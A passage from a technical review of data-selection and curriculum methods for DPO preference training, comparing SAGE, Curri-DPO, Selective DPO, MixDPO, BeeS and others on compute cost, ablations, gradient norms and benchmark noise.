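If convergence means reaching a plateau, SAGE's learning curves don't show "accelerated convergence". Wu and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the 1.5B model every 50 steps and tested each one on GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva and Gaokao. Both baselines levelled off early, while SAGE kept improving for longer and levelled off at a higher score.

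A more common measure of speed is how long each method takes to reach a set target. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019) introduced Selective-Backprop, which skips the backward pass for low-loss examples, and reports that the method reached target error rates up to 3.5 times as fast as ordinary training. Wu and colleagues give no comparable figure for SAGE.

Even a comparison against a target can mislead if it uses a checkpoint from the middle of a run. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) explain in *No Train No Gain* that a model tends to reach its best performance only then. At step 540, the full-data run would still have 235 steps to go, so its score would understate what a 540-step schedule could achieve. The random subset is a fairer comparison because it takes as many steps as SAGE.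 SAGE beat it by 2.0 points in the five-seed study, so at this size the selected pairs appear to improve the model more per step.

SAGE also reduces the number of backpropagated tokens. When Wu and colleagues varied the fraction of pairs that SAGE keeps, fractions of 0.4 to 0.6 worked best, giving higher accuracy than the full dataset with far fewer tokens. The number of tokens probably falls by a larger proportion than the number of pairs, because SAGE divides each score by length and so tends to keep shorter responses.

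These fractions were tested on the same four benchmarks as the learning curves. A fraction chosen because it did well on those benchmarks may do slightly less well on new problems.

### Time on the clock

SAGE saved tokens but did not shorten training. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that SAGE needs 3.1 units of computation, compared with 3 for ordinary training.

That estimate does predict a saving if SAGE keeps only 40% of the pairs throughout. But Wu and colleagues describe training time as similar in that case too, and attribute this to forward computation and system overheads. They trained on eight A800 graphics processors and split each long sequence across them, so communication between processors may account for some of the overhead.

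For the same compute, SAGE's gain in the five-seed study is therefore its 1.2-point lead over the full dataset, rather than its 2.0-point lead over the random subset. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) also counts the compute used for selection as well as training. Under its assumptions, the best selection method depends on the compute budget, and a gradient-based method that uses more compute than one epoch of training is never the best choice. SAGE's scores need only forward passes, so each scoring pass through the data takes about a third of the compute of a training epoch.

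Counting all the computation can shrink a speed-up considerably. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduced RHO-LOSS, which scores examples with the help of a second model. On a large set of clothing images from the web, training with RHO-LOSS took 2 epochs to reach the best accuracy that uniform sampling achieved in 50. That is 25 times fewer epochs, but only 2.7 times fewer arithmetic operations when those used for selection are included.

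Kaddour and colleagues tested both Selective-Backprop and RHO-LOSS in a different setting, the pre-training of BERT, a language model with about 120 million parameters. They gave every method the same training time, adjusted to the speed of a reference machine, and let the learning rate decay fully within that time. After 24 hours, ordinary training scored 78.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 77.9 for Selective-Backprop and 77.8 for RHO-LOSS. After 6 hours, ordinary training led by more than a point. Selection gave no advantage even when they ignored the extra time it took.

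These results show that gains from selection can disappear when the baseline gets a properly adjusted schedule and equal time. They don't show that SAGE would fail the same test, because BERT's pre-training data is much larger and less uniform than a few thousand preference pairs. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) cites several other studies in which elaborate selection did not consistently beat random selection.

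Selecting pairs once, before training, can save a lot of time. *DOG-DPO* (2026) presents a safety-training method that computes an embedding (a numerical summary) of each pair and picks a diverse subset of 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000. Selection and training together were 6.4 to 6.8 times as fast as DPO on the entire pool. Most of the speedup comes from training on only 12% of the pairs. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on a random subset of the same size would be about 8.6 times as fast, and selection takes only 3 to 4% of the time of a full run.

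SAGE cannot approach this speed, because it scores every pair with the model it is training and still keeps most of them.

### What smaller gradient norms show

The revised abstract's claim about smoother optimization is based on gradient norms recorded during training. Training on the full dataset produced large norms with frequent spikes, while the norms with SAGE were smaller and varied less. Wu and colleagues interpret this as more reliable optimization.

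But the two traces come from different data. Each step's gradient norm is for the current training batch, and SAGE chooses those batches. The trace can become smoother because the policy has reached a region where gradients are small and steady, or because SAGE has left out the pairs that produce large gradients in any region.

The timing suggests that the choice of data matters. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues report that SAGE reduced gradient norms from early in training. The score can have had little influence by then, because SAGE keeps every pair in its first pool and drops few from the next ones. But the first pools contain more easy pairs than the full dataset, which could change the gradients from the first step.

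Later in training, the score should raise the gradient norms, because it favours responses the policy is getting wrong, and the NCA loss is steeper for those than for responses on which the policy has not moved. The norms could still fall if the selected pairs are shorter, since gradients tend to grow with length.

Length does not seem to be the whole explanation. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues say that the spikes return when they remove the curvature term from the score. Without this term, the score favours short pairs even more, so if length alone determined the norms, the trace should have become even smoother. The curvature term may therefore have some effect on stability, as the higher rate of spikes among high-curvature pairs also suggests.

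Smaller gradients don't by themselves show that training is better, because a batch of saturated pairs gives the smallest gradients and teaches the model almost nothing. In *DOG-DPO*, a version that selects purely by quality picks uniformly easy, high-margin pairs. It minimized the training gradient, but the resulting model failed against attackers who adapt their prompts to its defences. Smaller gradients also don't necessarily mean shorter steps, because Adam largely compensates for a lasting change in gradient size.

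Measuring both policies on the same data would separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues could set aside a fixed batch of pairs and compute its gradient norm at each checkpoint of both runs. If the SAGE policy had smaller and steadier norms on this batch too, the difference would come from the policy. They could also raise the learning rate until each method fails. A more stable method should tolerate a higher rate, which could speed up training.

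### What the pools and the score contribute

To separate the effects of the pools and the score, Wu and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model without each one. The table shows the results on four benchmarks. The figures for the version without pools come from the revised paper.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | Gaokao | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 74.8 | 57.2 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
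| Without the pools | 74.5 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| Without selection by score | 73.9 | 55.3 | 17.5 | 47.1 | 48.5 |

The first version of the paper listed exactly the same scores for training without pools as for the untrained Qwen model. Preference training would be unlikely to leave every score unchanged, so this was probably a copying mistake. The new figures still support the old text's conclusion that removing the pools does only modest harm.

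Judging by the five-seed study, the difference between two single runs on these four tests has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the 0.8-point loss without the pools could easily be chance. The 2.2-point loss without the score is probably a real effect. Most of SAGE's gain seems to come from choosing pairs, though removing only the curvature term hurt performance about as much as removing the whole score.

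The version without the score is also a rough test of the pools alone. It averaged 48.5%, slightly below the five-seed averages on the same tests for the full dataset (49.4%) and the random subset (49.0%). The gap is too small to show that the pools do harm, but if their order helped much, this version should have beaten both baselines.

Wu and colleagues also varied how often SAGE moves to a new pool and scores it. Refreshing every 25 steps gave the best final accuracy, and refreshing more or less often did slightly worse. They explain that scores become outdated if SAGE refreshes too rarely, and that refreshing very often adds overhead for little benefit. The second explanation could account for why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it was lower, since more recent scores should describe the policy at least as well. Smaller pools might make the selection worse, because SAGE then compares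 each pair with fewer others. The differences may instead be due to chance, which would fit Wu and colleagues' conclusion that SAGE isn't sensitive to the interval.

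## Does training from easy pairs to hard pairs help?

SAGE's pools run from easy to hard, but removing them lowered its performance by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Other methods depend on this order, called a curriculum. They rank the preference pairs by difficulty, usually before training begins, and start with the easiest.

A proper test of a curriculum compares it with a control run that uses the same pairs, stages, number of steps and learning rate, but puts the pairs in random order. Without this control, a gain could come from anything else the method changed.

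### Why order could matter

A DPO update on one pair also moves the margins of other pairs, because all pairs share the model's parameters. After a small step of size η on pair i, the margin of pair j changes by about

Δm_j = η (1 − p_i) ∇m_i · ∇m_j

If an easy pair and a hard pair push the parameters in similar directions, the dot product of their gradients is positive, and training on the easy pair also raises the hard pair's margin. A hard pair whose margin has reached 1 before its turn comes has a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the dot product is negative, training on the easy pair lowers the hard pair's margin, so the hard pair is already misranked when training reaches it and its weight is above 0.5. A single short step makes little difference, but the effect builds up over thousands of similar pairs.

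The learning rate matters too, because most schedules lower it towards the end of training. Summing the learning rate over the steps in a stage roughly measures how far that stage can move the model. The table divides training into three equal stages.

| Learning-rate schedule | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Straight line down to zero | 56% | 33% | 11% |
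| Cosine curve down to zero | 61% | 33% | 6% |

A curriculum can use every pair, but with a falling learning rate it acts as a mild filter on the hard pairs, which come last. Under a cosine schedule, hard pairs in the last stage have about a tenth of the influence of easy pairs in the first, whereas filtering them out would give them none.

With a constant learning rate, the last pairs have more influence instead, because later updates can undo earlier ones. In the example with three annotators, training for a long stage on the two pairs that favour A, then for another long stage on the pair that favours B, would leave the policy favouring B.

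Comparing the curriculum with ordinary random-order training therefore can't fully explain a gain. The curriculum may help because easy pairs come first, or because it makes smaller updates on hard pairs. A second control could separate these effects by shuffling the pairs but shrinking the updates on hard ones as much as the curriculum does.

### The first curricula for DPO

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues introduced in 2024. GPT-4 or a human judge ranks four responses to each prompt. The best and worst responses form an easy pair, the best and third-best a medium pair, and the top two a hard pair. Training has one stage for each level, and each new stage uses the policy from the previous one as its reference model, which resets every margin to zero.

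Kumar and colleagues object that this ranks difficulty only within a prompt. An "easy" pair for one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair for another.

Li and Zhang (*2D-Curri-DPO*, 2025) compared their own implementation of Curri-DPO with a run that shuffled the same three pairs per prompt. They started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and tested on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. Curri-DPO scored 7.45 and the shuffled run 6.91. But the shuffled run had one stage and a fixed reference model, so the gap includes the effect of replacing the reference model in Curri-DPO. With another model and dataset, Curri-DPO scored higher on MT-Bench (5.73 against 5.44) but had a lower win rate on the Vicuna Bench questions (71.5% against 73.7%).

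*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a matched control for image generators. A reward model scored the images generated for each prompt, and pairs with a larger gap between their scores counted as easier. Training began with the easiest of five groups of pairs and added another group every 400 steps, so the last 8,400 of its 10,000 steps drew from all five. Plain DPO took the same number of steps with pairs in random order, and both used a constant learning rate.

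The curriculum scored higher than plain DPO in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and reward model in the main results, but the size of the gain varied widely. On one dataset, a fast image generator's human-preference score was 0.299 with plain DPO, only 0.008 above the untrained model, and 0.324 with the curriculum. On another dataset, the curriculum's gain over plain DPO was 0.004, with standard deviations of about 0.002. Nine people also rated the images from 1 to 5, and for the same generator they judged that the curriculum's images matched their prompts better (3.44 against 2.85).

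These results suggest that the first 16% of training can still affect the outcome after a long stretch on mixed pairs. However, Croitoru and colleagues also excluded pairs with nearly equal scores from the curriculum. If plain DPO kept those pairs, some of the gain came from filtering.

### Ordering by prompt and by pair

The gap between two responses doesn't show how hard the prompt is. Li and Zhang compare solving 2x + 5 = 15 with proving Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Both prompts can produce a pair in which one response is clearly better, even though the second is far harder. The method therefore uses two measures of difficulty.

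Prompt complexity measures how much the reference model's answers to a prompt vary. It is the standard deviation of perplexity across ten sampled answers, where each perplexity is computed under a separate, fixed language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so fluent, predictable text has a low value.

This is an indirect measure. A request for a poem can produce ten very different but acceptable answers, while a difficult mathematics problem can produce ten equally fluent wrong solutions. The April 2025 version of the paper is also inconsistent about which measure it uses, because its description of the experiments names a different one, based on several models.

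Pairwise distinguishability is the absolute difference between the two responses' quality scores, which come from GPT-4 or human rankings. A pair is easy when this difference is large.

The method splits each measure into thirds, which gives a grid of nine cells, and trains on one cell at a time. The best order for the main dataset, UltraFeedback, follows the sum of the two difficulty ranks. If two cells have the same sum, the one with the clearer preferences comes first:

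1. Simple prompts with clear preferences
2. Medium prompts with clear preferences
3. Simple prompts with medium preferences
4. Complex prompts with clear preferences
5. Medium prompts with medium preferences
6. Simple prompts with subtle preferences
7. Complex prompts with medium preferences
8. Medium prompts with subtle preferences
9. Complex prompts with subtle preferences

The program makes the transitions between stages less abrupt in two ways. At the start of each stage, it mixes in pairs from the previous cell. Every 50 steps, it also estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, and copies the current policy into the reference model only if the estimate exceeds 0.05.

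In the April 2025 version, the full method scored 7.71 on MT-Bench. Removing the mixing between stages lowered this to 7.59, and keeping the original reference model throughout lowered it to 7.40. The shuffled run, which also kept the original reference model, scored 6.91. The reference updates thus account for about 0.31 of the 0.80 points between the full method and the shuffled run, and the order and the stages account for the remaining 0.49.

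Small score differences in this version are hard to trust because it labels the scores on reasoning questions "hypothesized" and gives the same model a score of 7.25 in one table and 7.30 in another.

The version for KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, adds the missing control, a run with the same nine stages but with the pairs in random order. The table gives MT-Bench scores from both versions. Scores differ by about a point between the versions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

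| Training | April 2025 version | KDD 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 7.08 | 8.15 |
| All pairs shuffled, one stage | 6.91 | – |
| Nine stages in random order | – | 8.08 |
| Curriculum by pair difficulty only | 7.45 | 8.28 |
| Curriculum by both measures | 7.71 | 8.48 |

The random-order run did no better than standard DPO, so splitting the training into stages did not help by itself. The curriculum's gain is slightly larger when measured against this control (0.40 points) than against standard DPO (0.33 points). Ordering pairs by a single measure gives half of the 0.40-point gain.

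If grades on individual questions have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.22, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

This applies to the claim about data efficiency, where the curriculum scored 8.25 with half the data and standard DPO scored 8.15 with the full dataset. The comparison may also be easier on the curriculum than it sounds. In the April 2025 experiments, standard DPO trained on one pair per prompt and the curriculum on three. If the later experiments did the same, half of the curriculum's data was still 1.5 times as many pairs as standard DPO had.

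The same difference affects where the method appears to help most. In the April 2025 version, its win rate was 15.3 points above standard DPO's on complex prompts with subtle preferences, but only 5.5 points above on simple prompts with clear ones. Standard DPO used only the best and worst responses, so its training data included hardly any subtle preferences. Training it on such pairs, in any order, might have closed some of the gap.

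The learning rate schedule makes it less likely that the final stage produced this gain. The rate rose over the first tenth of training and then fell linearly. If one schedule covered all nine stages, the last stage received about 1.4% of the learning rate summed over all training steps, compared with 21% for the second stage.

Li and Zhang also trained on data with 20% of the preference labels flipped. Their difficulty measure can't identify the flipped pairs, because swapping the two responses leaves the absolute difference in score unchanged. A flipped pair with a large gap still counts as easy and comes early, when the learning rate is high. If the method does tolerate flipped labels, it must be for some reason other than postponing the bad pairs.

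### Why a lower loss doesn't show faster learning

In the KDD 2026 version, the curriculum run ended with a loss of 0.42, and the random-order run with 0.51. If all pairs had the same margin, these losses would correspond to margins of about 0.65 and 0.41.

A training loss, like SAGE's gradient norms, depends on which pairs are in the current batch. Under the same policy, pairs with clear preferences tend to have a lower loss than subtle ones, so an easy-to-hard run can have a lower loss early on without having learned more. According to its caption, the paper's figure shows validation loss, which is measured on pairs kept out of training. This avoids the problem as long as both runs use the same validation pairs.

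The choice of reference model can still distort the comparison. Suppose training has given every validation pair a margin of 1 relative to the starting model, so the loss is 0.31. If the program had replaced the reference model when the margin was 0.6, the same policy would now have a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. Two runs that last replaced their reference models at different times can therefore have different losses even if their policies are equally good.

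Kumar and colleagues avoid this by leaving the reference model out of their measurements. They count how often the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and track the average difference between the two log-probabilities.

A lower loss can also come from larger margins on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Raising the margin from 1 to 3 on a third of the pairs lowers the average loss by about 0.09, as much as the gap between the two runs, without changing any ranking. A run's final loss also doesn't measure how quickly the run reached it.

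Pooled DPO, which shuffles all the pairs together, had roughly three times the loss variance of the curriculum. If the variance was measured between training batches, some of this difference would appear even if the curriculum didn't make training steadier, because shuffled batches mix easy and hard pairs while the batches within a stage resemble each other. The same result on a fixed validation set would be better evidence of steadier training.

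### When hard pairs also come up less often

Some curricula change both the order of the pairs and how often training uses each one. Kumar and colleagues developed one for safety training, in which the chosen response is safe and the rejected one harmful. They have the model answer each prompt before training, then convert its answer and the pair's two responses into embeddings. A pair is easy if the model's answer is more similar to the safe response than to the harmful one. Unlike the ranking in Curri-DPO, this similarity score puts all pairs on a single scale.

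Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, with a new reference model for each. Within a stage, the program draws only from the easiest pairs at first and gradually admits harder ones. At step t of T, the eligible share of the stage's pairs is

c(t) = √[(1 − c₀²) t/T + c₀²]

where c₀ is the share at the start. If c₀ is close to zero, the easiest half is eligible after a quarter of the stage, and the hardest pairs become eligible only at the very end.

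Easy pairs therefore come up much more often. Let d be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest pair in the stage to 1 for the hardest. The pair becomes eligible when t/T reaches d². From then on, its chance of being drawn, relative to uniform sampling, is 1/√(t/T). Adding this up over the rest of the stage gives

2(1 − d)

Compared with uniform sampling, the program draws the easiest pair about twice as often and pairs in the hardest tenth only a tenth as often on average. The schedule therefore partly filters out hard pairs, even though it never formally drops any.

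Kumar and colleagues report that their method lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar types of prompt by 13.6 percentage points, averaged over three model families and three seeds. It also lowered the success rate of five kinds of attack on the model's safeguards by 16.5 points. The gain probably doesn't come from postponing mislabelled pairs, because a judge model had already kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one.

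The shuffled DPO baseline almost always takes the same number of steps as curriculum training, but it has one stage, keeps the reference model fixed and uses all pairs equally often. A gain over that baseline can come from any of these differences. A closer control would keep the stages, the reference updates and how often each pair appears, and shuffle only the order.

### What to do with pairs that have almost equal ratings

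The hardest pairs in most curricula are those whose two responses received similar ratings. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine whether DPO should use these pairs at all. The "margin" in the title is the difference between the two ratings in the dataset, called the rating gap here to distinguish it from the DPO margin m.

One study split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 pairs from each. The larger the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. In another test, DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had the same rating lowered Llama's length-corrected win rate from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%, but raised a Mistral model's rate from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%. Ties therefore provided a poor training signal, but were not consistently harmful.

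Pang and colleagues suspect that when the two responses in a pair are similar, DPO lowers the probability of both. Their method, MixDPO, trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from easy to hard, and then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 hardest pairs, which have a gap below 0.5. This last phase raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one, so the recorded preference only determines which response the model learns to imitate.

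The next table shows the Llama model's win rates in percent. Selective DPO, the filtering method, drops difficult pairs instead. Arena-Hard is another benchmark where a model judges the answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO with two tenths of the data swapped | 8.7 | 30.3 | – |

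MixDPO clearly beats filtering on AlpacaEval 2 but loses to both alternatives on Arena-Hard. Another project trained and released most of the baseline models, while Pang and colleagues tried several learning rates for MixDPO. The gap between MixDPO and ordinary DPO therefore reflects more than the treatment of hard pairs.

A better-matched comparison uses a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and every method was run with the same five learning rates. MixDPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 9.2%, compared with 3.6% for Selective DPO and 2.9% for DPO. With a Qwen model and equal learning rates, however, MixDPO scored 3.5%, Selective DPO 3.1% and DPO 2.4%. The standard errors reported for similar scores are about 0.7 points, so MixDPO's 0.4-point lead over Selective DPO could easily be chance.

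The last row of the first comparison comes from a test of robustness to rating errors. Pang and colleagues sorted the pairs by difficulty and swapped the hardest tenth with the next tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and supervised fine-tuning on the slightly easier ones. They stress that the result is still comparable to the baselines, but the swap erased MixDPO's entire lead over Selective DPO, even though it only exchanged neighbouring groups. Either DPO on the very hardest pairs harms the model a lot, or MixDPO's gain depends on ratings being more precise than they usually are.

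Moving more pairs into the last phase made the results even worse. When that phase included all pairs with a gap below 1.5, about half of the dataset, the length-corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, roughly the same as before any preference training. The long final phase may have undone what the model had learned from DPO, or too few pairs may have been left for DPO.

Pang and colleagues also report that sorting the pairs from easy to hard beat random order with DPO alone. The hardest pairs, those with a gap below 0.5, make up 12% of the data and come last in this order. Under a single cosine schedule, they would receive only about 0.3% of the total learning rate, so sorted DPO would barely train on them. Its advantage over random order would then be hard to distinguish from the benefit of leaving those pairs out.

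## Should training favour easy, hard or misranked pairs?

A curriculum leaves the hardest pairs until the end. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop them altogether in a method called Selective DPO. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead train only on the hardest tenth of the data. Both groups report that DPO training on their subset usually works at least as well as training on the full dataset.

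Both methods rank pairs by the DPO margin that another model gives them, but they keep opposite ends of the ranking, so they disagree about more than what "hard" means.

### Dropping the pairs that other models get wrong

A policy can memorize its training pairs, so its margins on those pairs don't show how hard they were to learn. Gao and colleagues therefore score each pair with models that never trained on it. They split the dataset into random halves, train one model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three different splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair, and average the three losses to get the pair's validation loss. They call the six models "reference models", but "scoring models" is clearer because they are separate from the frozen reference model in the DPO formula.

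A high validation loss means that a pair has a small or negative margin. If the loss from a single scoring model is above 0.69, that model misranks the pair. Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss (half of the dataset in the main experiments) and trains on them from easy to hard.

By the earlier compute estimates, training with this scoring takes 13.5 units per pair, four and a half times as much as ordinary training. The six half-size runs take 9 units, the validation losses 3 and the final training 1.5.

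A fixed ranking makes sense only if some pairs are reliably harder than others. To check this, Gao and colleagues recorded the "learned step" of 300 held-out pairs, the step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times each on different subsets of the data, and the order in which the models learned the pairs was very similar across runs. Averaged over a model's runs, validation loss and learned step had a rank correlation of about 0.93, which justifies using validation loss, the measure that takes less compute. But the consistent order doesn't show why a pair is hard. A mislabelled pair would also be learned late in every run, because training on the correctly labelled pairs pushes the model towards the opposite preference.

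Gao and colleagues then trained Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, using three seeds. All four did better when trained on the easiest 50 or 60% of the pairs than on the full data in random order. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

The next table compares Selective DPO with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. The numbers are win rates in percent.

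| Model and benchmark | DPO | Selective DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 15.1 | 27.1 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 15.5 | 25.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 18.2 | 24.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 24.1 | 8.2 |

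The "9–16%" improvement in the abstract refers to percentage points of raw win rate, which doesn't correct for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. In the main MixDPO comparison, Selective DPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared after correcting for length. Gao and colleagues also chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after testing on the same 805 AlpacaEval questions, with a reward model as judge. This may have helped their method a little.

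They attribute the harm from hard pairs to the model's limited capacity rather than to wrong labels. In one test, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This rules out only the possibility that most of the labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70% wrong. Flipping only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's rankings raised DPO's length-corrected win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This is better evidence that wrong labels explain only part of the gain, though the reward model makes mistakes too.

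### Keeping the pairs with the largest margins

Deng and colleagues also favour clear pairs, but they don't rely on implicit rewards alone. Their method, BeeS, combines the margins of a small DPO-trained model with those of a separate reward model, because the two turned out to be only weakly correlated. The program cuts off extreme margins and maps the rest onto a straight line from 0 to 1, which it treats as the probability that the label is right. If the two sources give probabilities P₁ and P₂, the combined probability is

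P₁P₂ / [P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)]

Two sources with scores of 0.7 combine to 0.84, while scores of 0.9 and 0.2 combine to only 0.69. A score of 0 from either source makes the result 0, which excludes the pair.

One of their experiments directly compares easy, boundary and misranked pairs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each group and used GPT-4 as the judge. They grouped the pairs by the small model's implicit margins after training it on 2,000 random pairs. The table gives win rates in percent.

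| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Random pairs | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Misranked pairs did worst on all three datasets, far below random pairs. Pairs near the boundary also did slightly worse than random pairs on every dataset. Pairs with large implicit margins worked well for dialogue but badly for summaries, where adding the reward model's margins greatly improved the results.

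The training loss fell about as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, so the model could easily learn the misranked pairs, but learning them made its answers worse. This is better explained by wrong or unhelpful labels than by pairs too subtle for the model, although consistently bad pairs are probably easier to learn alone than mixed with good ones.

In a second set of experiments, Deng and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on 6,000 pairs selected by BeeS, about a tenth of the data. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.4 to 4 points higher than those of models trained on the full dataset, and 5 to 10 points higher than those of models trained on random subsets of the same size. With Qwen models, the gain over the full dataset was 6.5 points at 7 billion parameters but only 0.2 at 14 billion, which would fit the idea that larger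 models handle the remaining pairs better.

### Keeping the pairs with the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues base their opposite rule on the size of the gradient. They argue that well-labelled pairs have margins of zero or more, and that within this range the gradient weight 1 − p is largest at zero. The policy is also most uncertain there, so they expect it to learn the most from boundary pairs.

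Their rule doesn't match this argument, however, because it keeps the pairs with the lowest signed margins, starting with the most strongly negative. If the scoring model misranks 20% of the dataset, every pair in the lowest tenth is misranked, and most may be confident errors rather than pairs near the boundary. The rule is then closer to SAGE's than to one that selects uncertain pairs.

Qi and colleagues also take the margins from a different model than the one they train, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has already finished preference training. The policy they train on the selected pairs starts with a margin of zero and a gradient weight of 0.5 on every pair, regardless of the pair's margin under the scoring model. A small margin under the scoring model might still predict which pairs the policy will learn slowly.

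The results are still better than those of random selection. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Each selection method kept 10% of the data.

| Dataset | Smallest margins | Random | Selective DPO | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
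| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave higher win rates than training on random pairs on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. No single gain is convincing, because a win rate near 20% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each answer is scored as a win or a loss. If the two methods were equally good, the smallest margins would still come out ahead on all four datasets one time in 16. On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the pairs also beat training on the full dataset, so much of the apparent benefit of selection there came from using less data.

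Selective DPO never beat random selection in this comparison, but a 10% version of the method is a weak baseline. Gao and colleagues kept half of the data, and they found that keeping too little limits training to the simplest pairs and lowers performance.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Their subset beat a random one on all four datasets, but the full data had a higher total score than their subset on three. On Skywork, selecting the longest pairs gained 1.1 points over random selection, while selecting the pairs with the smallest margins gained 4.0, so a preference for long responses doesn't explain the whole advantage.

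They recommend keeping 10 to 15% of the data, based on this test with SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences:

| Share kept | RewardBench total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8 |
| 10% | 70.6 |
| 15% | 71.1 |
| 20% | 70.8 |
| 30% | 69.8 |
| 50% | 69.9 |
| 100% | 70.1 |

The scores differ by only 1.3 points from 10% upwards, so none of those percentages is clearly best. The drop at 5% is much larger. A shortage of data probably didn't cause it, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and Qi and colleagues got a score of 75.9 from fewer than 8,000 Skywork pairs. More likely, the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins are poor training data, and adding the next 5% partly compensates for them.

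Selection saved time on Skywork, where scoring and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on the full dataset. Scoring requires forward passes through two models, which takes 2 units per pair. If training also runs the reference model, ordinary training takes 4 units per pair and the whole selection method takes 2.4. The estimated ratio is therefore 0.6, close to the measured 0.66.

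### When a confident error is a wrong label

A wrong label can also produce a strongly negative margin, so a rule that favours confident errors also selects mislabelled pairs. Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs are flipped, and the scoring model recognizes the truly better response in 90% of pairs, whether or not the label is flipped. The margin is then negative for 450 of the 500 flipped pairs, where the model is right, and for 950 of the 9,500 correctly labelled pairs, where it is wrong. A rule that selects the 1,000 most negative margins draws only from these 1,400 pairs. If both kinds of pair have equally negative margins, 32% of the selected pairs are mislabelled, compared with 5% of the full dataset.

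The true share of wrong labels is probably higher, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. Suppose the margin in favour of the truly better response follows a bell curve, and flipping a label only reverses the margin's sign. The flipped pairs then have more extreme negative margins than the model's own errors, so the share of wrong labels depends on how much of the data the rule selects.

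| Share selected | Mislabelled, if the model is right on 70% of pairs | Mislabelled, if it is right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% | 83% |
| 5% | 24% | 67% |
| 10% | 19% | 42% |
| 20% | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 8% | 10% |

With the more accurate model, 42% of the top tenth is mislabelled, more than eight times the rate in the whole dataset. A more accurate scoring model increases the mislabelled share because fewer of its disagreements with the labels are its own errors. Selecting less data also increases that share.

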